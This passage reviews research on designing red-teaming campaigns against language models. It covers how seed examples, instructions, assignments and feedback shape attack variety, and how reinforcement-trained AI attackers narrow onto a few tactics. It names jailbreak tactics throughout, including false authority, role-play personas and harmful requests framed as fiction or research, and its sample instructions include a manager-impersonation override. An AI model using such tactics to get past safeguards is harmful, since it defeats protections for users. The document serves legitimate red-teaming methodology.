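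The results for design problems are less consistent. The paper *Design fixation* reports that one attempt to repeat Jansson and Smith's experiments failed, and that Gero and Purcell later succeeded with advanced mechanical engineering students. *Idea fixation in design* reports that Purcell and Gero found no fixation of the traditional kind among industrial design students. One suggested reason for the difference is that engineering courses teach design largely through existing solutions. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar approach, found that their methods and results varied greatly.

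Warnings worked better in a later experiment than in the 1993 study. Chrysikou and Weisberg repeated the design experiment in 2005 with psychology undergraduates. When they told participants to avoid the example's specific flaws, copying fell to about the level of people who had seen no example. A precise warning may work even when a general request to be different does not.

### Why people copy

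Smith and colleagues attribute the copying to memory. Features that people have just seen come to mind more easily, and people may use them without realising where they came from. *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999) supports this account. Participants saw example creatures whose shared features all had to do with hostility, then drew creatures with other hostile features that had not appeared in any of the examples. Since participants cannot have copied those features, the examples seem to have made the whole idea of hostility easier to recall.

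Evidence on the effect of a delay partly supports this explanation. Smith and colleagues found no significant change in copying after 23 minutes, while Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that a delay increased it. Theories of accidental plagiarism predict an increase, because people forget the source of an idea sooner than the idea itself.

People may also treat an example as a sign of what the requester wants. Smith and colleagues designed their third experiment to test this. If students had copied to please the experimenter, asking them to be different should have reduced the copying, and asking them to stay close should have changed little because they were already doing so. The results matched neither prediction.

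Paid workers may still stay close to the samples because they want their work to be accepted. The psychology students were meeting a course requirement, so they had little reason to worry about whether anyone liked their creatures. A crowdworker who strays from the samples risks having the work rejected and losing the payment. The workers who rewrote course questions probably used the samples to judge how much change was acceptable, which would explain why those who saw simple word swaps made safer changes.

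A third possible reason is that copying saves effort, but the evidence for this is thin. Smith's students drew about three creatures each whether or not they had seen examples, so copying did not help them draw more. In Jiang's study, workers who saw the word-swap samples took a median of 27 seconds, against 36 for those who saw the more adventurous samples, but the difference may be due to chance. Effort should matter more when people are paid by volume, as Anthropic's crowdworkers were in 2022, but neither study varied the basic payment for each item.

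Variety can also fall when people don't copy the examples. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* discusses the possibility that examples use up the likely solutions before people start looking for their own. Suppose a seed example shows the most obvious tactic, and attackers leave it out, as the buyer hoped, because the buyer already has it. Their collection will then contain one tactic fewer. This could explain a drop in the number of different ideas, but not the extra tails and antennae in Smith's experiments.

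A buyer can partly tell these causes apart by seeing what reduces copying. If attackers are guessing what the buyer wants, telling them clearly that the buyer has enough attacks like the seed should help. If they are saving effort, changing their pay should work better. If the cause is memory, neither may be enough, and the choice of example matters more.

### When examples help

The largest body of evidence is more favourable to examples than the individual experiments suggest. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and covered fewer categories, as the fixation research would predict, but their ideas were also more novel. The more closely people copied the examples, the better their solutions tended to be, perhaps because the examples already solved part of the problem.

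These benefits were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one unfamiliar area thoroughly instead of jumping between different kinds of solution.

Novel ideas can still produce a collection with little variety. If a hundred attackers all see the same unusual seed, each attack may look new compared with last year's data while closely resembling the other ninety-nine. The finding that people covered fewer categories points to this risk. Such narrowing could be acceptable to a buyer who wants depth in one neglected area, but not if the goal is to discover unknown weaknesses.

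Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, proposed that some examples restrict people's ideas and others stimulate new ones. In red-teaming, showing experienced attackers a common form of role-play would probably restrict their ideas. Showing them an attack through a feature that nobody had thought of as a target might stimulate new ones.

Examples also explain a task. Three of the five practitioners surveyed in *LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) said that the examples in instructions determine how varied the resulting data is. The team built the LINGO tool to reduce such bias, on the principle that examples must be informative enough to convey the task but diverse enough not to constrain people's work. These aims can conflict: in the paraphrase experiment, the samples that led to the most accurate work also led to the least adventurous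 rewording.

### Attackers who face a resisting model

The main difference between these experiments and red-teaming is that an attack can succeed or fail, and the target model's reply shows the attacker which. If a seed's tactic works on the target, attackers have a further reason to repeat it, and they could copy more than people did in the laboratory. If the company has already trained the target to resist that tactic, attackers who copy it will get refusals and may soon try something else. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to how much attackers will copy in a campaign. They are most relevant to an attacker's first few attempts, before the model's replies have had much influence.

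Red-teamers also seem likely to leave out what their examples leave out. The lack of attacks on code in Anthropic's 2022 data is consistent with the measuring-cup result, since none of the four sample topics concerned code, although crowdworkers might not have thought of it anyway. An attacker can learn from a refusal that a known method has stopped working, but not that they have overlooked a whole area.

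It is less clear whether people copy tactics as readily as surface features. Parmar and colleagues counted short word patterns, and Smith and colleagues counted tails and legs, which are all more concrete than a tactic. The experiment with hostile creatures suggests that people can absorb a general idea without reusing its details. So attackers who see three seeds based on false authority might invent other ways to impersonate someone powerful, in quite different words.

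The improvement in quality may only partly carry over to red-teaming. Examples should still help attackers understand what counts as a violation, much as they helped workers write correct paraphrases. But while designers can copy a good feature of a cup without making it less useful, an attack loses its value once a company trains against it, as happened with the contest attacks that OpenAI replayed against GPT-5.6. Closer copies of a well-known attack may well be worse for this reason.

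Experience may reduce the influence of a seed, because a specialist who knows thirty tactics has more alternatives than a crowdworker who knows none. But Jansson and Smith found fixation among professional designers as well as students. Their studies used drawings, though, which may have had a stronger influence than the text most red-teamers see.

Finally, people can fixate on their own ideas. *Whose ideas are most fixating, your own or other people's?* describes an experiment in which engineering students worked on ten structural design tasks. Some solved the first five themselves, and the others watched someone else solve them. In the last five tasks, the students who had worked out their own solutions stuck to earlier ideas more often than those who had watched. An attacker who sees no seed examples could similarly settle on the first tactic that works and use it for the rest of the campaign.

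## Writing the instructions and choosing the examples

Attacks can lack variety even when the instructions contain no seed examples, so the rest of the instructions matter too. Whoever writes them has to decide how narrowly to name the harm, whether to define it, what kind of examples to show and how many, and whether to show everyone the same ones. A large experiment reported in November 2026 tested several of these choices, but its attackers were AI models. Two studies with human red-teamers add detail, but neither compared groups doing the same task with different instructions.

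### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

After reviewing 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues tested whether some of the differences they had found affect the attack success rate. They started from five real sets of instructions written for people. These came from Anthropic's 2022 campaign, Meta's 2021 exercise, the KAIST exercise on regional stereotypes, a study of cybersecurity professionals that the paper credits to Gray Swan, and a public contest that it credits to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

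GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model with openly available weights, rewrote each template for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version. PAIR, a program that repeatedly revises an attack in response to the target's replies, refined these attacks against five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks and 20,812 usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

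| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named as a subtype | 16.1% |
| Subtype plus one specific request | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| No definition of the harm | 18.7% |
| Definition of the harm | 15.1% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Examples | 21.7% |

Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model by 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under attack, but this depends on which models are tested. When they added a well-defended proprietary model as a sixth target, the estimated variation between targets grew enough that the factor for changing the model would be about 5.7.

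### How narrowly to name the harm

The broadest instructions named only a general harm, such as physical harm. The next level named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the narrowest also gave one specific request to aim for. The averages in the table combine two patterns. For harm to autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the narrowest, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, success was highest with the narrowest instructions, at 22.7%, and lowest with the middle level, at 16.0%.

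The target's defences probably explain part of this. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks on physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and 5.3% with the narrowest. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggered refusals. Human red-teamers may be less affected because they can disguise what they want, whereas many of the AI attacker's first drafts were plain requests for dangerous instructions.

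None of these figures measures variety. Attackers who are given one harm can still vary their tactics, and may have to once the obvious ones fail. Broad instructions let attackers choose among many harms, but they may still concentrate on a few. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions never covered. A buyer who wants broad coverage could therefore name many narrow harms and divide them among the attackers.

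### Whether to define the harm

The lower success rate with definitions is weak evidence against using them. Only the Meta and UK AISI templates counted as having a definition. But the prompt for rewriting the templates always included one, and that definition ended up in some versions of the Anthropic and KAIST instructions, which counted as having none. So the comparison is more between two templates and three others than between instructions with and without definitions.

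Attackers also need to know what they are looking for. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind red-teaming study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found that the people judging attacks sometimes disagreed because they read the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke a rule. An attacker with the same doubt might avoid fiction altogether or spend a day on stories that the buyer will reject, and either would distort the mix of tactics.

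The instructions can define what counts as a violation without suggesting a method of attack. The definition should describe the violating reply and how to treat common borderline cases, such as fiction, quotations and answers with a warning attached.

### What the result on examples shows

The success rate was 21.7% with examples and 14.4% without, but an example can raise success by giving every attacker the same working method. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example provides "an operational pattern to imitate". Someone looking for unknown weaknesses might prefer 14 successes from ten methods to 22 that all use the same method.

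The paper does not measure variety, but some of the attacks it prints closely follow the instructions. One rewritten version of Anthropic's template includes a sample topic in which the AI refuses to let users edit its output and tells them they are not capable of changing it. One of the attacks listed for that template asks the target to do exactly this in a customer-service reply. The rewriting prompt also mentioned a passage from the novel *Snow Crash*, and the book's title then appeared in attacks from the Meta and KAIST templates, which counted as having no examples. These few cases cannot show how common such copying was.

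It is also unclear how much of the higher success rate came from the examples. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI templates had examples, and they differed from the other three in many other ways. The UK AISI template was the longest, at 373 words, while the others had between 73 and 169. Meta's included instructions to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages short. Gray Swan's was meant for people breaking into computer systems, and some of the resulting first drafts made little sense as attacks on a chatbot, such as one about checking whether a roof hatch opens without a key. Templates with examples also produced unsuitable drafts, including one from the UK AISI template that asked for a coffee-shop logo.

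The main analysis adjusted for differences between templates and still found a significant effect of examples. When a stronger proprietary model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, the same kind of analysis gave a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect became highly significant when Feffer and colleagues removed the adjustment, which they argue had absorbed part of the examples' effect. That is possible, but five templates are too few to settle the question, however many attacks each one produces. A cleaner test would use Anthropic's instructions with and without the sample topics, and do the same for the other templates.

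The difference also varied by type of harm. For harm to autonomy, the success rate was 25.3% with examples and 12.9% without, while for psychological harm it was 20.7% with examples and 19.1% without.

A single model wrote all the attacks in the main experiment, so a hundred attacks don't reflect the different habits and knowledge that a hundred people would bring. The model also lacked paid workers' incentives to maximise their pay and avoid having work rejected. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants, which they hope to encourage.

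### Topics, tactics or complete attacks

The KAIST exercise shows in more detail how people use examples of tactics. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, who often face prejudice in South Korea because of where they studied. The participants had 45 minutes to make chatbots express this prejudice, and they judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

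Participants could use a hint card with six tactics, including giving the model a prejudiced persona, presenting it with a biased claim as true, and asking the model to report what society thinks. The card gave sentence patterns with blanks for the target group and the situation. The researchers took their example prompts from unrelated contexts to avoid steering people towards particular attacks.

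Most participants kept the card open in a separate window throughout. One said they kept returning to it at first and trying similar prompts, then got the hang of it. Participants found that the card helped them develop an intuition for attacking, but that many of its examples were too general. They wanted attacks on the same prejudice, or prompts that had worked for other participants. One person ignored the card and looked up methods in academic papers.

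These requests are understandable, but an example of a successful attack on the same target leaves participants the least to invent. The card supplied only a tactic and a sentence pattern, and participants filled in the rest from their own lives. One, a private tutor, built a scenario around what parents in a competitive neighbourhood might say about a tutor from a regional university.

Participants mostly used tactics that were on the card. Kim and colleagues labelled the tactics in each attack, which could combine several, and 95 of the 104 labels match a tactic on the card. The other nine describe attempts to make the conversation steadily more aggressive. But the study had no comparison group without the card, so participants might have thought of the same tactics anyway. The researchers also started their labelling from the card's categories, which makes a match more likely.

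The card does not seem to have pushed everyone into a single tactic, since the effective number of tactics, counting each label separately, was 5.0 out of a possible six. The most common tactic was the prejudiced persona, which 17 of the 20 participants used at least once. It was also first on the card as printed in the paper. A buyer who uses a similar list could shuffle the order for each person so that no tactic gains an advantage from always being first.

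Participants also repeated themselves. One used role-play in five of eight attacks and mostly changed the character the model had to play. A person given a card with several tactics can still reuse whichever one works first.

Instructions can also show an example of the result instead of the attack. Feffer and colleagues found that some instructions for people contrast valid findings with invalid ones. A sample reply that breaks the rule, next to one that does not, explains the task without showing how to get the rule-breaking reply. This could keep much of the accuracy that examples provide while giving attackers less of a method to copy.

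### How many examples to show

Creativity research gives no simple rule for how many examples to show. A single uncommon example helped designers most, while people inventing creatures copied more when they had seen more examples. What the examples have in common probably matters more than how many there are. Three attacks that make the same false claim of authority show only one tactic, even if their subjects differ.

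Before a campaign, it helps to list the tactic, harm, length and target feature of every example. Attackers are likely to repeat whatever all the examples share, and may omit whatever none of them includes. Code, for example, was missing from both Anthropic's sample topics and the attack data. If every example is a short text message to a chatbot, attackers may not think of using long documents or the tools available to the model.

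Adding an instruction to be creative takes little effort, but it can't replace this check. Feffer and colleagues cite a 1957 experiment in which such an instruction made people's responses more creative, and later studies in which the effect depended on the task and the rest of the instructions.

### Different assignments for different attackers

Attackers need not all receive the same instructions. In *STAR*, a program generated a separate assignment for each conversation from up to five parts, which the researchers call parameters:

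- a rule from the company's safety policy for the chatbot to break
- how aggressively to attack (low, medium or high)
- a type of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which attackers chose for themselves and had to enter before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

Attackers who could not think of a topic could request random suggestions from a public list of content categories. The demographic part had 15 values: four ethnic groups, three genders and eight combinations of the two. With three levels of aggression, this gives 45 assignments for each of these rules before the attacker chooses a topic.

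In January 2024, 227 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations in this way. The attacks covered the demographic groups fairly evenly, except for a few for which the researchers could not recruit enough people. Open instructions would be unlikely to produce such even coverage, because attackers would choose some groups far more often than others.

Weidinger and colleagues then compared their data with Anthropic's 2022 attacks, attacks from a 2023 public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, turned them into embeddings, and used software to sort them into 20 clusters, which reviewers named by subject.

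The three red-teaming efforts concentrated on different subjects. The largest clusters in *STAR* were about bias against women, racism and medical topics, which its assignments were meant to elicit. Anthropic's attackers focused on help with malicious acts, sexual or other explicit stories, and crime. The contest entrants focused on refusals and questions about the model's training, personal data, and passwords. Weidinger and colleagues judged from a map of the embeddings that *STAR*'s attacks covered a comparably broad range and clustered little, even though its instructions were more specific.

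The cluster counts are slightly less favourable. Applying the formula for the effective number of tactics to the 20 clusters gives 9.8 for *STAR*, 10.7 for Anthropic's data and 12.7 for the contest. The detailed assignments did not make the subjects more varied overall, though *STAR* came close to Anthropic's open campaign despite deliberately focusing on a few rules. The people, models and dates also differed, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. The clearest benefit of detailed assignments is control over what the attacks target.

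That control covers only the possibilities someone has thought to include. The cluster for software and image analysis contained 426 of the 3,165 conversations flagged by ordinary users, but none from *STAR*, one from Anthropic and 11 from the contest. A perfect match was unlikely, because flagged conversations are not attacks and *STAR* did not let attackers upload files, but a buyer could still compare the list of parameters with complaints from real users before a campaign starts.

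*STAR* did not assign tactics, and the comparison did not measure them, so attackers could have used the same role-play across 45 different assignments. The wording of an assignment can also suggest tactics by accident. The instructions for highly aggressive attacks mentioned begging, threatening, persuading and tricking the chatbot, and everyone assigned such attacks saw the same list.

A buyer could add tactics as a sixth parameter, but Weidinger and colleagues used five at most and warn that people can only keep track of so many requirements. Tactics might therefore have to replace another parameter. Some assignments should leave the tactic open, because an attacker who is always given a tactic has no reason to look for a new one.

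### Ways to reduce copying

Removing all examples is the simplest remedy, and it shows what attackers think of by themselves. But it did not make paraphrases more varied in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, and inexperienced attackers may need help. Even with the card, most of Kim's participants had failed prompts and stalled conversations early on, and they improved noticeably after their first success.

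A useful compromise is to let attackers work from their own ideas for the first few conversations and show them examples only afterwards. The buyer can see from those first conversations which tactics attackers use anyway, and avoid choosing those as examples. Some randomly chosen attackers should continue without examples if the buyer wants to measure copying cleanly, because attackers also change with practice between rounds.

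Deliberately varied examples work better if they differ in tactic as well as subject. But they still lead everyone towards the same short list. Giving each attacker a different random sample from a larger list avoids this. Suppose half of all attacks copy the tactic of the example shown, and the other half are spread evenly over twenty tactics. If everyone sees the same example, the effective number of tactics is about 8. If each attacker sees an example of one of the twenty tactics, chosen at random, the effective number is 20, even though individuals copy as much as they did before.

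Random samples also let researchers compare seeds, by comparing the attackers who saw one seed with those who saw another. However, the list limits what people see. If all twenty tactics are familiar, the collection will be varied but may contain nothing new.

Another remedy is to forbid patterns that are already common. In crowd work, this often means banning "taboo words" that are typical of earlier answers. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) tested taboo words on AI models that wrote paraphrases. Compared with a stripped-down version of the method, taboo words led to more distinct words in 19 of 30 cases and fewer in three. The differences were not statistically significant, and human writers may respond differently.

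In red-teaming, it makes more sense to forbid a tactic and have reviewers enforce the ban than to use taboo words. Taboo words would be too easy to evade, because an attacker can phrase the same false claim of authority in many ways. As with design flaws in the fixation research, a specific ban should work better than a general request to be different. But a ban also tells attackers about a tactic they might not have considered, so it is best to introduce it after the first round.

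Banning familiar tactics is unsuitable when the aim is to measure how vulnerable a model is. If one of them still works, the buyer needs to know, and forbidding it would make the model look safer than it is.

The last remedy is to use unusual earlier items as seeds. *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (2019) describes a way to do this when collecting paraphrases. Crowdworkers write a first batch, and software uses embeddings to find the sentences that differ most from the rest. Some of these are mistakes, which the method tries to remove. Workers then paraphrase the others in the next round.

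The evidence for this approach is mixed. In Jiang's experiment, people who started from an unusual paraphrase changed the wording more but made more mistakes. The 2024 study with AI writers tested two related methods, one that showed unusual earlier answers as hints and one that used them as starting points. Each increased the number of distinct words in only eight of 30 cases, and variety fell in more than half. These differences were not significant either.

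For attacks, a person should check each unusual item before anyone uses it as a seed, because software may select an attack that has a rare subject but a common tactic, or one whose author misunderstood the task. Spreading several unusual seeds among the attackers is also better than showing everyone the same one, which would soon become common.

### A sample instruction, rewritten

Suppose a company has a cooking assistant that should not give advice on anything else. A hurried first draft of the instructions might look like this:

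> Our assistant is only supposed to talk about cooking. Try to make it break this rule, and be creative! For example, you could say that you are its manager and that it may now give advice about cars.

The draft gives every attacker the same subject, the same tactic and nearly the same wording. It also leaves the rule unclear, since an attacker cannot tell whether a passing remark about cars would count. A better version for the first round would be:

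> Our assistant should give advice only about cooking. Your goal is to get usable advice from it about something else. An explanation of how to change a tyre would count, but a reply that only mentions tyres or declines to help with them would not. Choose your own subject and method. Before each conversation, describe your method in one sentence.

The example now shows a result instead of an attack. It might still draw some people towards cars, so the company could replace tyres with a different subject for each attacker. The one-sentence descriptions will help reviewers label the tactics later, but reviewers should check the descriptions against what the attackers did.

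Suppose the first round brings in many attacks that rely on false authority. The assignments for the second round could then look like this, with the parts in italics changing each time:

> In this conversation, you are *a retired teacher* who wants help with *planning a garden*. Use a method you have not tried yet. We have enough attacks that claim authority over the assistant, for instance by posing as its owner or developer, and will not accept more in this round.

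Some attackers could also receive a seed drawn at random from a list of less common tactics. The company should record the exact text each person saw, because otherwise it can't tell whether a tactic came from the attacker or the instructions.

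## Deciding what attackers learn about their success

Attackers learn something from every attempt because they see the target's reply. The buyer can add a verdict, a score, a ranking or a comment, and can choose when to show it. Such feedback usually helps attackers succeed more often, but they also learn from it which attacks are worth repeating. None of the studies below compared kinds of feedback for human red-teamers. The closest evidence comes from idea and design contests and from AI attackers in training.

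### Five kinds of feedback

The model's reply shows how an attack failed. A flat refusal suggests the request was too obvious, while a helpful but harmless answer suggests it was too vague. Both encourage the attacker to adjust the current attack instead of starting a new one. Attackers can also misread a reply, as the low agreement between Anthropic's workers and reviewers showed in 2022.

Attackers who see only a pass or fail verdict learn whether the reply broke the rule, but not why. After a pass, their safest next step is to send nearly the same attack again, and after a fail, they can't tell whether the attack almost worked or had no chance. This discourages new tactics most, because the first version of a new tactic is often clumsy and attackers may drop the tactic after one failure.

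A numerical score can reveal a near miss. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained AI attackers at Microsoft with a score of this kind. A judging model marked each reply from 0 to 10 for how closely it followed the attacker's goal (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d), and then

score = a × (c + d) ÷ 200

A reply with marks of 10, 2 and 8 scores 0.5, which gives the attacker a reason to keep going, whereas a verdict might just be "fail". But a harmless reply with marks of 10, 0 and 10 also scores 0.5. People who see only the total could spend a week collecting long, harmless answers, so it is better to show them the separate marks.

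A ranking shows attackers how they compare with others but not what to try next, so it mainly affects how hard they try and how much risk they take. Someone far behind may quit or risk an unusual attack, while the leader has little reason to experiment. If attackers can also see what the leader is doing, the ranking encourages them to copy it.

Reviewers' comments are the most useful feedback for beginners because they can explain why an attack failed and suggest what to try next. They also take the most staff time and can steer everyone towards the reviewer's own ideas. A comment such as "the reply stayed general, so it does not count" explains the rule, but a reviewer who writes "try a more convincing persona" to forty people gives them all the same tactic, much as a seed example would.

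### Repeating what works or trying something new

Attackers who repeat a proven tactic have fewer attempts left for testing new ones. Suppose ten attackers each use a different tactic and make the same number of attempts. Nine tactics succeed 15% of the time and one succeeds 40% of the time, so 100 attempts produce an average of 17.5 successes. If the buyer announces the best tactic and everyone switches to it, the average rises to 40, but the number of distinct tactics falls from ten to one.

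The better result depends on what the company will do with the attacks. If it completely repairs the weakness behind the best tactic, the attackers who switched to it have nothing left that works. The original ten would still produce 13.5 successes per 100 attempts through the other nine tactics, and the company would know about nine more weaknesses.

As a compromise, each attacker could spend half their attempts on the announced tactic and half on their own. This would yield about 29 successes per 100 attempts. All ten tactics would stay in use, but the effective number of tactics would drop to 5.3 because the announced one would make up 55% of attempts.

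Early results can also favor the wrong tactic. After ten attempts each, the 40% tactic would have more successes than any other only about 54% of the time, because one of the other nine often matches or beats it by luck. After fifty attempts each, it would almost always lead. Announcing results early could therefore lose the buyer most of the variety without making the attacks much more successful.

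### Repetition after success

Dell, the computer maker, ran a website called IdeaStorm where customers proposed products and improvements. Bayus's *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas over Time* (2013) found that people who had posted several ideas were more likely than one-time contributors to have one that Dell implemented. But they were unlikely to repeat that success, and their later ideas tended to resemble the ones Dell had already implemented.

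Bayus told UNC Kenan-Flagler, in *Crowdsourcing fresh thinking or online fad*, that someone whose idea has been implemented "tends to fixate on the implemented idea", and suggested that contributors were proposing what they thought would interest Dell. A pass verdict might affect a red-teamer in a similar way.

Dell did not choose the winners at random, though, so the study cannot show that success caused the repetition. Someone who knows a lot about laptop batteries may have one excellent idea about them and then several weaker ones, however Dell responds. Customers also could not test their ideas on a target model, so they had less to learn from between attempts than a red-teamer does.

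Another study of the same website, *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas Under Consumer Learning*, describes the opposite problem. New contributors overestimated the potential of their ideas and underestimated their cost to Dell, so the site at first filled up with ideas that Dell was unlikely to implement. Contributors became more realistic with experience. Attackers who are never told whether their attacks succeeded may likewise keep submitting ones that don't count as successes.

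### Ratings in logo contests

Companies that need a logo can hold an online contest in which freelance designers compete for a single prize. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) studies 4,294 such contests, which typically attracted about 35 designers and 115 designs. Sponsors could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest.

The ratings helped designers improve, especially those who had started badly. When a designer's first entry deserved one star, the chance that the second would be better was 26% if the designer had not yet seen the rating and 51% if they had. For a first entry worth four stars, the chances were 6% and 11%.

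In Gross's simple model of such a contest, designers who learn that their first design is good make small changes to it, and those who learn that it is poor start over. Without feedback, everyone starts over. If red-teamers behave the same way, seeing scores will lead unsuccessful attackers to try new tactics and successful ones to repeat what worked. Since successful attackers contribute most of the usable attacks, the collection could become more uniform even while many people are experimenting.

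Ratings also drove some designers away. Those with high ratings after their first entry were about 50% more likely to continue than those with low ratings, but even strong designers tended to stop if the ratings showed that they had almost no chance of winning, or had almost certainly won. In the model, a designer's chance of winning is

chance = own quality ÷ (own quality + rivals' total quality)

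where a designer's own quality is the sum over all their entries. If every design has a quality of 1 and the rivals' designs total 5, a second entry raises the chance from 17% to 29%. If they total 50, it raises it from 2.0% to 3.8%, which may not be worth an evening's work.

Gross then used the contest data to simulate other rules. In the simulations, rating every design produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as rating none, even though total participation fell. Designers produced more designs, and more top-rated ones, when they saw only their own ratings than when everyone saw all the ratings. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how designers weigh effort against the prize, and top ratings do not measure whether a design differs from the others.

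Wooten and Ulrich (2017), in *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback*, instead ran an experiment with six week-long logo contests. They gave designers one of three kinds of daily feedback: none, random ratings, or "directed" ratings that closely matched the entry's eventual quality, as judged by a panel of likely customers.

Directed feedback was associated with higher average quality, but not with better top entries. The top entries may even have been better with random feedback or none. Under directed feedback, entries also became more similar in quality as the contest went on. The higher average helps a buyer who wants many usable attacks. The top entries matter more to a buyer looking for one attack that nobody has thought of, and accurate scores may not improve those.

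Participation fell with feedback in Gross's contests but was higher with directed feedback in Wooten and Ulrich's. Wooten and Ulrich compared three treatments across only six contests, so Gross's much larger sample deserves more weight, although they controlled the feedback themselves. Neither study measured how many different design ideas the entries contained, and entries of equal quality can still be very different.

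The evidence on rankings is mixed as well. Gross describes an experiment in which showing competitors a leaderboard did not significantly change how many maths problems they attempted, but weak performers could make more mistakes, possibly because they took risks to catch up. In another study, high-school students whose report cards compared them with others got better grades on average. Risk-taking by weak performers might be useful in red-teaming, where little is lost when an attack fails and an unusual attack may reveal something.

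### AI attackers trained on success

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and call their version AdvGRPO. The attacker writes several attacks for the same harmful goal, and each attack gets an "advantage" that depends on how it did compared with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose four of sixteen attacks succeed, with each success scored 1 and each failure 0. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. All four successes get equal credit, even if they share one tactic. If all sixteen succeed, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker to look for alternatives.

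The attackers became very effective but settled on a few kinds of story. Most of the sampled attacks presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or a crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two corrections, both meant to keep the attacker's choice of words from becoming too predictable. One was a bonus for unpredictable wording at the start of each attack. The other, called OPEFO, rebalanced the training updates. They then compared three attackers after the same amount of training:

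| Training | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for unpredictable wording | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points and produced little new thinking. The attacker added documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants to its novels, but it still placed each request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this change as superficial. A buyer whose list separates fiction from false authority might say the attacker had added a second tactic. A stronger bonus made the attacks incoherent.

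The narrowness of these attacks may have weakened the model that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to resist them. With the larger of two attackers, training cut the success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of attacks people had shared online, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training on more varied attacks might have helped, but did not test this.

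Their comparison of the three attackers does not include an attacker from before training, so it cannot show how much variety was lost. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the loss in a later experiment and measured it. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both small open models. In each round the attacker trained twice, with success as its only reward, and then the target trained to refuse attacks that had just worked. The experiment had three separate runs of twelve rounds each.

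After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava divided the mean pairwise distance between attacks on the same request by the untrained attacker's mean, so a ratio of 1 meant no change. Before the experiment, Tava decided to count a run as narrowing only if the ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective.

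No run met this standard after four or eight rounds, but all three did after twelve, with ratios of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Tava measured this against the original target, without its later training.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling. A buyer who checks a campaign only in its first days could similarly miss a later decline.

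The tactics also changed. In the first three training batches, 14% of successful attacks used a story or a hypothetical question, compared with 63% in the last three. By the end of the first run, the share was 79%, and Tava's entropy figures convert to an effective number of about 2 tactics. In the third run, the effective number stayed between 3.5 and 4.4 throughout, although the attacks had become just as similar in meaning as in the first. Software assigned the tactic labels, and only to successful attacks, so they are a rough guide.

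Part of the measured decline came from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with confidence intervals that reached above 0.75 but stayed below 1. Tava also ended the experiment early, after seeing low ratios and partly for budget reasons, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are. Every run used the same reward and the same kind of target training, so the experiment cannot prove that rewarding success caused the narrowing.

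### Why people may respond differently

Training on a reward makes an attacker model more likely to write whatever scored well. A person who sees a high score can still decide to try something else, perhaps out of boredom or because the buyer has asked for variety. Tava's attacker could not respond to such a request because its reward depended only on success.

An AI attacker in training is also a single attacker, however many attacks it writes. Each success changes all its later attacks, much like the buyer in the worked example announcing the best tactic to everyone. If ten people saw only their own scores, each might settle on a different tactic, so the collection could remain varied even though each person's attacks were repetitive.

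Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training attacks, nearly as many as Anthropic's whole crowd wrote in 2022. Most people will finish a campaign long before they get that much practice, so they may stop while their attacks are still becoming more varied. But people can learn from one success, while a model usually needs many, so human attackers could also narrow their attacks much faster.

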